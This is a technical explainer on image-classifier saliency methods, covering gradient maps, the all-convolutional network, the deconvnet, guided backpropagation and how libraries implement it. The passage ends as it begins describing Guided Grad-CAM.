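# Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation: how two saliency methods work and how they compare

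## Saliency maps and the plain gradient

Integrated gradients and guided backpropagation are two methods for marking which parts of an input mattered to a neural network's output. Practitioners use them mostly on image classifiers, where the result is a saliency map, an image the size of the input in which each pixel's value represents how much that pixel mattered. Jost Tobias Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in 2014, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Both methods build on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which was already used as a saliency map itself.

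Suppose a classifier receives a photograph of a gazelle and computes a high score for the class "gazelle". A saliency map estimates which pixels that score depended on. Each map is for one image and one score, so a different photograph has a different map, and the same photograph should have a different map for the class "zebra". If the network recognises gazelles by the dry grass around them, a correct map will be bright on the grass rather than the animal. Maps are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand which pixels the network used. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, when a map looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault.

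### From pixels to a score and back

A colour image enters the network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. This sum, the response, is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern. A ReLU then replaces negative responses with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, which can be written as max(x, 0). Many networks also contain max-pooling layers, which divide the grid of responses into small regions and keep only the largest value in each. Further convolutional layers apply their filters to these grids instead of to pixels, and the last layers combine everything into one raw score per class, called a logit. Finally, a function called softmax turns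 the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The whole computation from pixels to scores is the forward pass, and each element that computes a number in it is a unit.

The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel value is the slope of the logit as that value changes slightly and all others stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all these slopes. A 224 by 224 RGB image has 150,528 of them, and estimating them by changing one value at a time would take a forward pass for each. A single backward pass computes the whole list. It starts at the chosen logit and moves down through the layers, multiplying the quantity that arrives from above (the backward signal) by each layer's slope, following the chain rule.

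*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) describes how the gradient passes back through each kind of layer. A convolutional layer applies the same filters, flipped, to the backward signal. A max-pooling layer sends the signal to the position that held the maximum and sends zero to the other positions in the region. A ReLU passes the signal unchanged where its forward input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere, because its slope is one for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Guided backpropagation differs from the true gradient only at ReLUs, where it also sets negative backward signals to zero.

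### The gradient map

The gradient map is the plain derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues arrived at it by way of a linear model, in which the score of class c for an image x is

S_c(x) = w_c · x + b_c

with one weight in w_c for each pixel value and a constant b_c. Here the size of a weight shows directly how strongly the score responds to its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image x₀ its tangent approximates it:

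S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀.

The gradient w takes the place of the weights, and a small change to the pixels with the largest derivatives moves the score most. Simonyan and colleagues noted that other researchers had applied a similar technique to Bayesian classifiers in 2010.

They also expected such pixels to lie on the object, which a large slope does not by itself guarantee. They supported this claim with results from a localisation contest. They took a network trained on 1.2 million images with class labels only and computed the gradient map for each test image. The top 5 per cent of pixels served as samples of the object and the bottom 30 per cent as samples of the background, and a standard colour-segmentation algorithm filled in the rest. Boxes drawn around the resulting regions had an error rate of 46.4 per cent. The winning entry reached 29.9 per cent and the team's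 own entry from the previous year 50.0 per cent, both with full supervision rather than class labels alone. So the maps contain information about where objects are. The segmentation step also contributed to this result, though, and finding an object is different from finding the pixels that a score depended on.

The gradient can be taken of a class's logit or of its probability, a choice that is easy to overlook. Simonyan and colleagues used the logit when they generated images to represent a class, because a class's probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for an output between 0 and 1, such as a probability. Two saliency maps for the same prediction may therefore be based on different quantities.

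### Gradient times input

A slope is not a contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a linear model of two investments, whose total value after ten years is

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂.

The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar is better invested in the second. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how much an extra dollar would add, while the gradient times the amount invested measures how much each investment contributed to the existing total.

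Gradient times input multiplies the gradient map, pixel by pixel, by the image. The result is a simple example of an attribution, a signed number for each input feature that measures its contribution to one output. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. In a linear model the estimate is exact, and the products add up to the score minus its constant term. In a deep network the estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant between the actual image and zero, which is usually false.

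Multiplying the gradient by the input tends to make maps sharper, but the added sharpness can be misleading. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) observe in *SmoothGrad* that a black-and-white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient map has none. A pixel with value zero also can never appear in the product. If zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave the ball dark however much the network relied on it. The meaning of zero depends on how the images were prepared. For a network trained on images with the average subtracted, as Simonyan's was, zero encodes an average colour.

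### Noise and flat regions

Most later methods respond to one of two complaints about the plain gradient. The more visible problem is noise. In the gradient map that Smilkov and colleagues show for a gazelle, bright pixels are scattered across the picture and match the animal only roughly. They noted that these pixels may really be central to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful even though it looks noisy. But they conjectured that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image, so their values at any single image are partly due to chance.

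To show the fluctuation, they gradually added a small random perturbation to a photograph. The first and last images looked identical, and the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values changed substantially. A single ReLU can behave this way. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU whose output stays at zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises. At that point the gradient jumps from 0 to 1, and gradient times input jumps from 0 to just over 10, although the output barely changes.

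SmoothGrad, the remedy Smilkov and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient maps of about 50 copies of the image, each with random noise added. The averaged maps look cleaner, which is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't prove it. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that the sharpening might have other causes, such as noise affecting different textures differently. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still described it as uncertain whether the noise in gradient maps encodes real features of the model or comes from the limits of the method.

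The other complaint is that the gradient can be near zero even for a feature with a large effect on the score, because the score has already levelled off at the image in question. Researchers call this saturation. If a network already gives an image a very high score for "gazelle", a slight change in the horns may hardly affect that score, even if the network would never have recognised the animal without them. Multiplying the gradient by the input does not help, since zero times any pixel value is still zero. Shrikumar and colleagues note that guided backpropagation has the same problem. Integrated gradients avoids it by taking gradients at many points between a neutral input and the image, including some where the score is still rising.

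The remedies for noise and for saturation are largely separate. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) groups later methods by which of the two problems they address, with averaging over nearby images addressing gradients that change abruptly and integrated gradients among the methods addressing saturation. A method that fixes one problem can still have the other. In their 2024 review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues list several variants of integrated gradients designed to suppress noise, and conclude that visible noise persists.

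### How the numbers become a picture

These methods output a grid of signed numbers, with three per pixel for a colour image. Displaying the grid as a picture takes several decisions, and researchers who decide differently can produce quite different pictures from the same numbers.

There are several ways to reduce a pixel's three colour channels to one value. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude, while Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) added up the three channels' scores. *There and Back Again* (2020) also considers the norm, the square root of the summed squares. If a pixel has derivatives of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1, the largest magnitude is 0.5 and the sum of the absolute values is 1.0, but the signed sum is zero, so the pixel disappears from the map.

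A saliency map can keep the gradient's sign or discard it. A signed map usually shows positive values, which are evidence for the class, in red and negative values, which are evidence against it, in blue. An absolute-value map shows only strength. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list both versions under the name saliency. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute version out of their comparison because it hides negative evidence. Smilkov and colleagues found signs useful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but got clearer pictures from absolute values on ordinary photographs. They suggest that the sign in photographs depends on context, since brightening a ball lowers the score for "ball" if the ball is dark on a light background but raises it if the ball is white on a dark one.

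The next step is to scale the values. A few pixels usually have gradients far above the rest, and scaling to the largest value may leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap values at the 99th percentile. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) follows a procedure from the same group, which takes absolute values, sums over the colour channels, caps at the 99th percentile, and scales to the range from 0 to 1. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) also sets everything below the 80th percentile to the minimum. This darkens about four fifths of the map, whichever saliency method produced it, and removes much of the noise.

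Keeping or discarding the signs in a saliency map can change whether a method appears to respond to what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the maps from before and after. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the maps still resembled each other in absolute value, and the outline of a bird in a photograph stayed visible. When signs were included, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost at once.

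### Picturing a unit and attributing a prediction

Saliency maps developed alongside images that show what a unit inside the network responds to. In one paper, Simonyan and colleagues presented both the gradient map and artificial images, which they generated by starting from a blank image and adjusting its pixels until the score for a class was high. Each artificial image represents the class as the network has learned it and isn't tied to any particular photograph.

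The deconvnet, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published in 2013, is closer to the gradient map because it starts from a photograph. The user picks a unit, sets all other activations in that layer to zero, and projects the remaining one back to the pixels, which produces a picture of the pattern that activated the unit. Smilkov and colleagues recount that these pictures helped researchers find units that had learned nothing meaningful and improve the network accordingly. According to Wang and colleagues, Springenberg's group built a network without max-pooling layers, found that the deconvnet performed poorly on it, and proposed guided backpropagation as a new visualisation method.

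Guided backpropagation also came to be used as a saliency method. Its backward pass can start from a class logit as easily as from a unit in the middle of the network, and the result then looks like a very clean saliency map. By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues listed it among attribution methods and criticized it for breaking a rule that they thought every attribution should obey. A year later, Adebayo and colleagues tested it as an explanation of a model's predictions.

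Using guided backpropagation for attribution rather than visualisation changed the standard it had to meet. A visualisation of what excites a unit succeeds if a person can recognise the pattern in it and the unit does respond to that pattern. An attribution has to account for a particular output, including the evidence against the class, and a method that discards negative signals during the backward pass is poorly suited to that. Guided backpropagation was appealing as a visualisation because its maps are sharp, but sharpness has no bearing on whether a map gives the right pixels credit for the score.

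## The all-convolutional network and why it needed a new visualisation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), a study of which components a convolutional network needs to recognise objects. Nearly all such networks at the time alternated convolutional layers with max-pooling layers and ended in a few dense layers, in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. They removed the max-pooling and dense layers, leaving only convolutions and a final averaging step. This network classified small images about as well as networks with pooling.

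### Two ways to remove pooling

Each filter in a convolutional layer produces its own grid of responses, or channel. Write f(x, y, u) for the response at position (x, y) in channel u. A pooling layer reduces a small square of each channel to one number, which in general form is

s(i, j, u) = ( Σ_h Σ_w |f(ri + h, rj + w, u)|^p )^(1/p)

The offsets h and w run over the square, from −1 to 1 if it is 3 by 3. The stride r is the number of positions the square moves between outputs, so a stride of 2 halves the height and width of the grid. The exponent p sets how much the largest response dominates. For two responses of 3 and 4, p = 1 gives 7 and p = 2 gives 5. As p goes to infinity, the result approaches the maximum, 4, which is what max-pooling returns.

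A convolutional layer followed by a ReLU computes

c(i, j, o) = max(0, Σ_h Σ_w Σ_u θ(h, w, u, o) · f(ri + h, rj + w, u))

where θ holds the weights of filter o. Both operations read the same square of the layer below, and both can use a stride of 2. But pooling applies a fixed rule to each channel separately, while a convolution combines all the channels using weights that it learns in training.

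Springenberg and colleagues considered three reasons why pooling might help. It could make the network less sensitive to small changes in the image, and because it handles each channel separately, it could make training easier. Pooling also shrinks the grid, so later filters cover a larger part of the image. They guessed that only the shrinking was crucial. If so, a convolution with a stride of 2 should work just as well.

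The simplest way to test this is to delete each pooling layer and raise the stride of the convolution before it from 1 to 2. This adds no weights, but it keeps only the top-left response in each region, however large the others are. The alternative is to replace each pooling layer with a new stride-2 convolution, so that the network learns how to shrink the grid. A single convolution with a ReLU can't reproduce max-pooling exactly. The new layers also add weights, so any improvement might come from the larger network.

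Springenberg and colleagues replaced the dense layers with 1-by-1 convolutions, following *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013). A 1-by-1 convolution computes weighted sums of the channels at each position. If the last such layer has one filter per class, it gives every position a score for every class, and averaging over all positions gives one score per class. With ten classes and a 6 by 6 grid of 192 channels, a dense layer would need 69,120 weights, while the 1-by-1 convolution needs 1,920.

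Lin and colleagues tested the averaging on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their network had an error rate of 10.41 per cent with averaging and 11.59 per cent with a dense layer. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to reduce overfitting, lowered the dense version's error to 10.88 per cent. Springenberg and colleagues also found that dense layers raised the error rate of their own networks by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

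### All-CNN-C layer by layer

All-CNN-C, the network that performed best in their main comparison, has nine convolutional layers, each followed by a ReLU.

| Layer | Operation | Output grid and channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input | colour image | 32 × 32 × 3 |
| 1 | 3 × 3 convolution | 32 × 32 × 96 |
| 2 | 3 × 3 convolution | 32 × 32 × 96 |
| 3 | 3 × 3 convolution, stride 2 | 16 × 16 × 96 |
| 4 | 3 × 3 convolution | 16 × 16 × 192 |
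| 5 | 3 × 3 convolution | 16 × 16 × 192 |
| 6 | 3 × 3 convolution, stride 2 | 8 × 8 × 192 |
| 7 | 3 × 3 convolution | 6 × 6 × 192 |
| 8 | 1 × 1 convolution | 6 × 6 × 192 |
| 9 | 1 × 1 convolution | 6 × 6 × 10 |
| Output | average over positions, then softmax | 10 probabilities |

Layers 3 and 6 replace the max-pooling layers of an ordinary network. Layer 7 reduces the grid from 8 by 8 to 6 by 6 because its filters are applied without padding. Each of the 36 remaining positions depends on a patch of 27 by 27 pixels, which is most of the image. If layers 3 and 6 had a stride of 1, the same filters would cover only 15 by 15 pixels. Averaging scores over positions only makes sense if each patch contains enough of the image to identify the object, so the network needs to shrink the grid even if it doesn't need pooling to do it.

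### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Springenberg and colleagues started from three ordinary networks with max-pooling, called Models A, B and C, and built three variants of each. The Strided variant drops the pooling layers and increases the stride of the convolutions before them. The All-CNN variant replaces each pooling layer with a new stride-2 convolution. The ConvPool variant adds the same new convolutions with a stride of 1 and keeps the max-pooling after them. These are the error rates in per cent, without data augmentation (that is, without adding altered copies of the training images):

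| Base network | Unchanged | Strided | ConvPool | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12.47 | 13.46 | 10.21 | 10.30 |
| Model B | 10.20 | 10.98 | 9.33 | 9.10 |
| Model C | 9.74 | 10.19 | 9.31 | 9.08 |

Increasing the stride alone made every network worse, though only by 0.45 to 0.99 points. All-CNN-C beat Model C by 0.66 points, but it also has two more layers. Springenberg and colleagues report about 1.3 million weights for Model C, close to All-CNN-C's 1.4 million, but the layers they list add up to only about 0.95 million. ConvPool-CNN-C controls for the difference in size, because it has exactly as many weights as All-CNN-C and differs only in how it shrinks the grid. It kept pooling and still beat Model C by 0.43 points, so most of All-CNN-C's gain came from the extra layers.

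The remaining gap of 0.23 points between ConvPool-CNN-C and All-CNN-C corresponds to 23 test images, and for Model A the gap is slightly in the other direction. Each network has only one reported result, with no measure of variation between training runs. The learning rate was the only setting tuned separately for each network. The results therefore support the claim that max-pooling is unnecessary on this task, but they don't show that removing it helps.

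All-CNN-C also did well against other networks of 2014. When Springenberg and colleagues added mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the training images, its error on CIFAR-10 fell to 7.25 per cent, against 7.97 per cent for the best earlier network in their comparison. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its error was 33.71 per cent. The only method that did better on CIFAR-100 had an error of 31.45 per cent in a single pass, using a variant of max-pooling and a network with about 50 million parameters.

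Springenberg and colleagues trained an enlarged version of All-CNN-B on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network's top-1 error, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, was 41.2 per cent. The network with which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues made their 2012 breakthrough on ImageNet had an error of 40.7 per cent, but it had six times as many parameters as the all-convolutional network, which had fewer than 10 million. Springenberg and colleagues called their result a proof of concept. They didn't train a matching network with pooling, and their network differs from Krizhevsky's in many ways besides pooling.

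Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, later changed only the pooling in a network similar to Krizhevsky's, using ImageNet photographs reduced to 128 pixels. Strided convolutions matched max-pooling, with accuracies of 47.2 and 47.1 per cent, but adding max-pooling and average-pooling together did better, at 48.3 per cent.

Some evidence also suggests that networks can do without pooling because they can learn from data to tolerate small distortions. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018), Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues slightly warped images and measured how much each layer's responses changed. Before training, networks with pooling were more stable. After training, networks with and without pooling had nearly the same pattern of stability across layers. Both had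 learned smoother filters, which make responses more stable.

### What became of the design

Strided convolution and global averaging both became standard. ResNet, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, shrinks its grids mostly with stride-2 convolutions and averages over all positions near the end. It still has one max-pooling layer after the first convolution and one dense layer after the averaging. *LogAvgExp Provides a Principled and Performant Global Pooling Operator* (2021) describes global pooling before the output as prevalent and pooling in the middle of a network as increasingly rare.

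Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, removed ResNet's remaining max-pooling layer too, replacing it and the convolution before it with a single 4 by 4 convolution with a stride of 4. Accuracy went from 79.4 to 79.5 per cent. Their finished design, ConvNeXt, reached 87.8 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 58.8 per cent for the 2014 network. ConvNeXt is still in use. Haberer, Wilhelm and Landsiedel (2026), in *Slimmable ConvNeXt*, adapted it to devices with different amounts of computing power and kept its strided convolutions and global averaging.

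### The deconvnet and its switches

Training enough networks to measure the effect of max-pooling on ImageNet required too much computation in 2014, so Springenberg and colleagues looked instead at what their one ImageNet network had learned. They began with the deconvnet from Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass on the photograph. At each max-pooling layer, the deconvnet records which position in each region held the maximum. These recorded positions are the switches. The deconvnet then takes the one activation that the user has kept and works down towards the pixels, repeating three operations:

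1. Unpooling enlarges the grid, using the switches to put each value back in its place.
2. Rectification applies a ReLU to the backward signal, setting negative values to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that responses in the forward pass are never negative after a ReLU, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either.
3. Filtering applies the layer's flipped filters, as the gradient's backward pass does.

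Suppose a 2 by 2 region contains the responses 1 and 7 in its top row and 3 and 2 in its bottom row. Max-pooling passes on the 7, and the switch records "top right". If a value of 4 later arrives from above, unpooling puts it in the top right corner and fills the other three positions with zeros. Without the switch, there would be no record of which position to use. The true gradient treats max-pooling the same way, and the deconvnet differs from it mainly at the ReLUs.

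The switches put each piece of the signal back where the photograph produced the strongest responses, so the picture is specific to that photograph and resembles a small part of it. Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of each channel separately and found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, and dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth. One channel in the fifth layer responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have little in common, and the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

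The pictures also showed artefacts in the early layers of Krizhevsky's network. Zeiler and Fergus removed them by using smaller filters and a smaller stride in the first layer, and classification improved. To check the pictures, they covered parts of photographs with a grey square. A channel's activity dropped sharply when the square hid the structure shown in that channel's projection, which is evidence that the structure was activating the channel. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports that max-pooling can make deconvnet pictures recognisable even in a network with random weights, so a recognisable picture is weaker evidence by itself.

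### A network without switches

An all-convolutional network has no maxima to record. The deconvnet reverses a stride-2 convolution by spreading each value over a 3 by 3 square in proportion to the filter's weights, which are the same for every photograph. Its rectification step depends only on the backward signal. The photograph therefore affects only the size of the starting activation, and with it the brightness of the resulting picture.

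This is an advantage for the lower layers, because the deconvnet can show what a filter responds to without an input image. Springenberg and colleagues did this for the first three layers of their ImageNet network. The first layer of an image classifier usually learns Gabor filters, striped patterns that respond to edges in a particular direction. In their network, these appeared only in the third layer.

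The deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues attributed this to the greater variation that units in those layers tolerate. A unit in a low layer responds to roughly one pattern, so one picture can represent it, but a unit in a high layer might respond to dog faces of many shapes and in many positions, which no single image can represent. A useful picture of a high-layer unit therefore has to show what activated it in a particular photograph, and without switches the deconvnet has no information about that photograph.

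They also gave the deconvnet artificial switches by replacing the strides in the trained network with 2 by 2 max-pooling. The deconvnet's pictures were still poorer than those from guided backpropagation, possibly, they noted, because the network hadn't been trained with pooling. Even without pooling, a forward pass leaves another record of the photograph, namely which ReLUs had positive inputs. The plain gradient uses this record, but the deconvnet doesn't use it. Guided backpropagation combines it with the deconvnet's rule of discarding negative signals.

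## How guided backpropagation works

Guided backpropagation changes the ordinary backward pass only at the ReLUs. Each ReLU passes the signal down only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal from above is positive.

### The rule at a ReLU

Let x be the number that entered a ReLU in the forward pass, R the backward signal that arrives from the layer above, and R′ the signal that the ReLU passes to the layer below. The indicator 1[x > 0] is one if x is positive and zero otherwise. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, give rules equivalent to these:

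- Plain gradient: R′ = 1[x > 0] · R
- Deconvnet: R′ = max(0, R)
- Guided backpropagation: R′ = 1[x > 0] · max(0, R)

Here are the three rules applied to a layer of four units:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input x | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Backward signal R | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Plain gradient | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

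Unit A was active, but a larger output from it would lower the score. The plain gradient passes back its signal of −1, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation set it to zero. A larger output from unit B would raise the score, but this photograph didn't activate it. The deconvnet still passes its signal back because its rule doesn't depend on x. Unit C was active and a larger output from it would raise the score, so it is the only one of the three whose signal guided backpropagation passes back.

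Springenberg and colleagues wanted to show what excites a unit. Negative signals come from lower units that reduce its activation, so removing them should leave the pattern that the unit responds to. The condition on x makes the picture depend on the photograph, as the switches do in the deconvnet.

### What happens to evidence against the class

Suppose a pixel value p feeds two units, a and b, which both output max(0, p), and the score is

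S = 2a − 3b.

For any positive p, the gradient is 2 − 3 = −1. Guided backpropagation starts with signals of 2 at unit a and −3 at unit b, drops the −3, and assigns the pixel a value of 2. Raising p by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, but the pixel's value of 2 suggests an increase of 0.2.

The error can grow from layer to layer. If p were the output of a lower ReLU, that ReLU would receive a signal of 2 and pass it on, although p's true effect on the score is negative. The 2014 ImageNet network has twelve layers of ReLUs, and each one removes the negative part of a signal that the layers above have already altered.

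Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged that the result is not a true gradient but an "imputed version". In the small example, it is the true gradient of a different function, 2a, which is the score without its negative term. In a deeper network, the sign of a lower unit's signal depends on which higher units the photograph activated, so the method drops different connections for different photographs. The maps therefore generally don't show the gradient of any single function of the image. *When Explanations Lie*, a study of modified backpropagation, similarly defines the whole family as methods that pass back a custom relevance score in place of the gradient.

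A guided backpropagation map can still contain negative values. The signal leaving the lowest ReLU is never negative, but it then passes through the first convolution, whose weights can be positive or negative. A negative value means that darkening the pixel would increase the response of first-layer units that received a positive signal. Unlike a negative value in an attribution, it doesn't mean that the pixel is evidence against the class.

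### The 2014 comparison

Springenberg and colleagues tried the method on their ImageNet network, whose convolutional layers they numbered conv1 to conv12. For each filter in conv6 and conv9, they took the ten image patches that activated it most strongly and made a guided backpropagation map from each patch. A viewer can compare the ten maps side by side to judge what the patches have in common.

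They compared all three methods at the top of the network, on conv12 and on the class scores after global averaging. Each map started from the single largest activation in the layer. They had added max-pooling to supply the deconvnet's switches. The deconvnet failed completely without it, while guided backpropagation worked equally well either way.

To check whether the late addition of pooling explained the result, they also tested Caffenet, which was trained with max-pooling, starting from the largest activation in its last dense layer. Guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures for the four photographs they showed, so the late addition of pooling can't be the whole explanation.

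All of this evidence was visual, with no measurements. Springenberg and colleagues showed pictures for a handful of photographs and judged some sharper than others. They didn't test whether covering the bright pixels lowered the unit's activation, as Zeiler and Fergus had done with a grey square. They also chose strong activations, so the pictures don't show how the method behaves when a prediction is weak or wrong. Adebayo and colleagues later found that guided backpropagation maps barely changed when they randomised a network's higher layers.

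Other early comparisons also judged the maps by eye. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of several methods on photographs of a bird and a saxophone. They then used it to compare four networks with top-1 errors from 41.8 to 23.4 per cent, and found that the more accurate networks had more sharply focused maps. But they showed only two photographs, and the networks differed in design as well as accuracy, so the sharper focus may have come from the design. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2021), in *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found guided backpropagation only slightly sharper than the plain gradient on a 34-layer ResNet.

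### Running it in software

Guided backpropagation needs no training and takes about as long as the plain gradient:

1. Run a forward pass on the photograph and keep the input to every ReLU.
2. Choose a logit or a unit inside the network, and set its backward signal to 1 and all others in that layer to 0.
3. Run one backward pass, using the guided rule at each ReLU.
4. Read off the values that reach the pixels, and restore the ordinary ReLUs.

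Software libraries change the ReLU's backward pass in one of two ways. TorchRay and MONAI, a medical-imaging library, define a replacement ReLU whose backward function applies both conditions. Captum, Meta's library of attribution methods for PyTorch, keeps the network's own ReLUs and attaches to each one a hook, a small function that runs during the backward pass. The ReLU computes its usual gradient, and the hook then sets negative values to zero. Both approaches give the same map because a ReLU's slope is never negative, so negative gradients can be set to zero before or after multiplying by the slope.

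Captum attaches hooks only to ReLUs written as modules, which are objects stored in the network, and misses those written as plain function calls. Captum's *FAQ* warns that guided backpropagation won't work properly with function calls. Judging by the code, a ReLU written this way keeps its true gradient, so a network with only such ReLUs would produce a plain gradient map labelled as guided backpropagation. The code raises no error, and it displays its usual notice about setting hooks whether or not it has found any ReLUs. Captum also can't apply the method to models compiled with PyTorch's JIT compiler, because these don't support hooks.

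Programmers often use one ReLU module at several points in a network, which may also cause problems. Captum warns against this for DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) but not for guided backpropagation. The guided hook uses only the signal passing through it at that moment, so reuse should do less harm. It can still affect visualizations of units inside the network. If the chosen layer is a reused module, Captum generally computes the result for its last use, which may be much higher in the network than the user intended.

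Users also have to decide whether to change the ReLUs in dense layers. The all-convolutional network had none, but many networks do. Arras and colleagues tested both options on a network with four convolutional and seven dense layers, trained to answer questions about pictures of geometric shapes. They scored each map from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out the object in question. Guided backpropagation scored about 0.10 higher with its rule applied to every ReLU than with it applied only to those in convolutional layers. The deconvnet scored about 0.15 higher with its rule in the convolutional layers only, and close to zero with it everywhere. This is probably because the deconvnet then ignores which dense units were active, and this network's dense layers combine the picture with the question. Captum changes every ReLU module, including those in dense layers.

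### Networks without ReLUs

Many recent networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them the norm in modern architectures. Of the six image networks it describes, four use the smooth functions GELU or SiLU, one mixes ReLUs with smooth components, and only ResNet101 uses ReLUs throughout.

*DAVE* (2026), which concerns attribution for vision transformers, writes these functions as the input multiplied by a smooth gate:

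GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)
SiLU(x) = x · σ(x)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ(x) is the logistic function. Both gates rise gradually from 0 to 1. A ReLU has the same form, with a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

The gate and the slope are the same number for a ReLU, but they differ for a GELU, whose slope can be negative. At x = −1, the GELU's gate is 0.16 and its slope is −0.08. The slope is negative there because, moving left from zero, the curve dips below zero and then rises back towards it. *Real World Large Scale Recommendation Systems Reproducibility and Smooth Activations* (2022) notes that GELU and Swish, another name for SiLU, both have a region where the gradient changes direction.

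The guided rule can therefore be carried over to a GELU in several ways. The table below applies four of them to units A to D from the earlier example, with the same forward inputs and backward signals:

| Possible rule for a GELU | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient, for comparison | −1.09 | −0.33 | 5.06 | 0.26 |
| Multiply by the slope, then remove negative values | 0 | 0 | 5.06 | 0.26 |
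| Remove negative signals, then multiply by the slope | 0 | −0.33 | 5.06 | 0 |
| Keep the true gradient only where x and R are both positive | 0 | 0 | 5.06 | 0 |
| Remove negative signals, then multiply by the gate | 0 | 0.63 | 4.99 | 0 |

With a ReLU, all four rules give the same result of 0, 0, 5 and 0. With a GELU, each gives a different result, and the 2014 paper gives no basis for choosing between them because its rule was written for ReLUs. Removing negative signals before multiplying by the slope creates a new negative signal at unit B, although the method is meant to remove such signals.

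*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) modifies backpropagation in a different way. It replaces the slope of a ReLU, SiLU or GELU with a soft gate, so units just below the threshold still contribute to the map. A temperature setting controls how sharply the gate opens. The method keeps negative backward signals, so it isn't a version of guided backpropagation for networks with these activations.

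Software libraries differ in how they handle activations other than ReLU. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* states that guided backpropagation makes sense only for models that contain ReLUs. Captum's code modifies only ReLUs, so it returns the plain gradient for a network with only GELUs and a mixture of the two methods for a network with both. Olympus lets users choose which type of activation layer to modify and uses ReLU by default. Two papers could therefore report guided backpropagation on the same network but use different computations.

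Guided backpropagation is also harder to apply to vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information between them through attention. Attention computes weighted averages whose weights depend on the image, and it has no ReLU at which to apply the rule. Transformers also have skip connections, which add a layer's input directly to its output, so negative signals can travel back through the network without passing through any GELU. Even with an agreed rule for GELUs, users would have to decide whether to clip the signal in attention and skip connections too.

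### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation also forms half of a popular combined method, Guided Grad-CAM. The other half, Grad-CAM, produces a coarse map of the regions that support a particular class. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where each channel still has a grid of positions. Let A_k(i, j) be the response of channel k at position (i, j), and S_c the score of class c. As Ayyar and colleagues describe it, Grad-CAM first gives each channel a weight, its average gradient over all positions:

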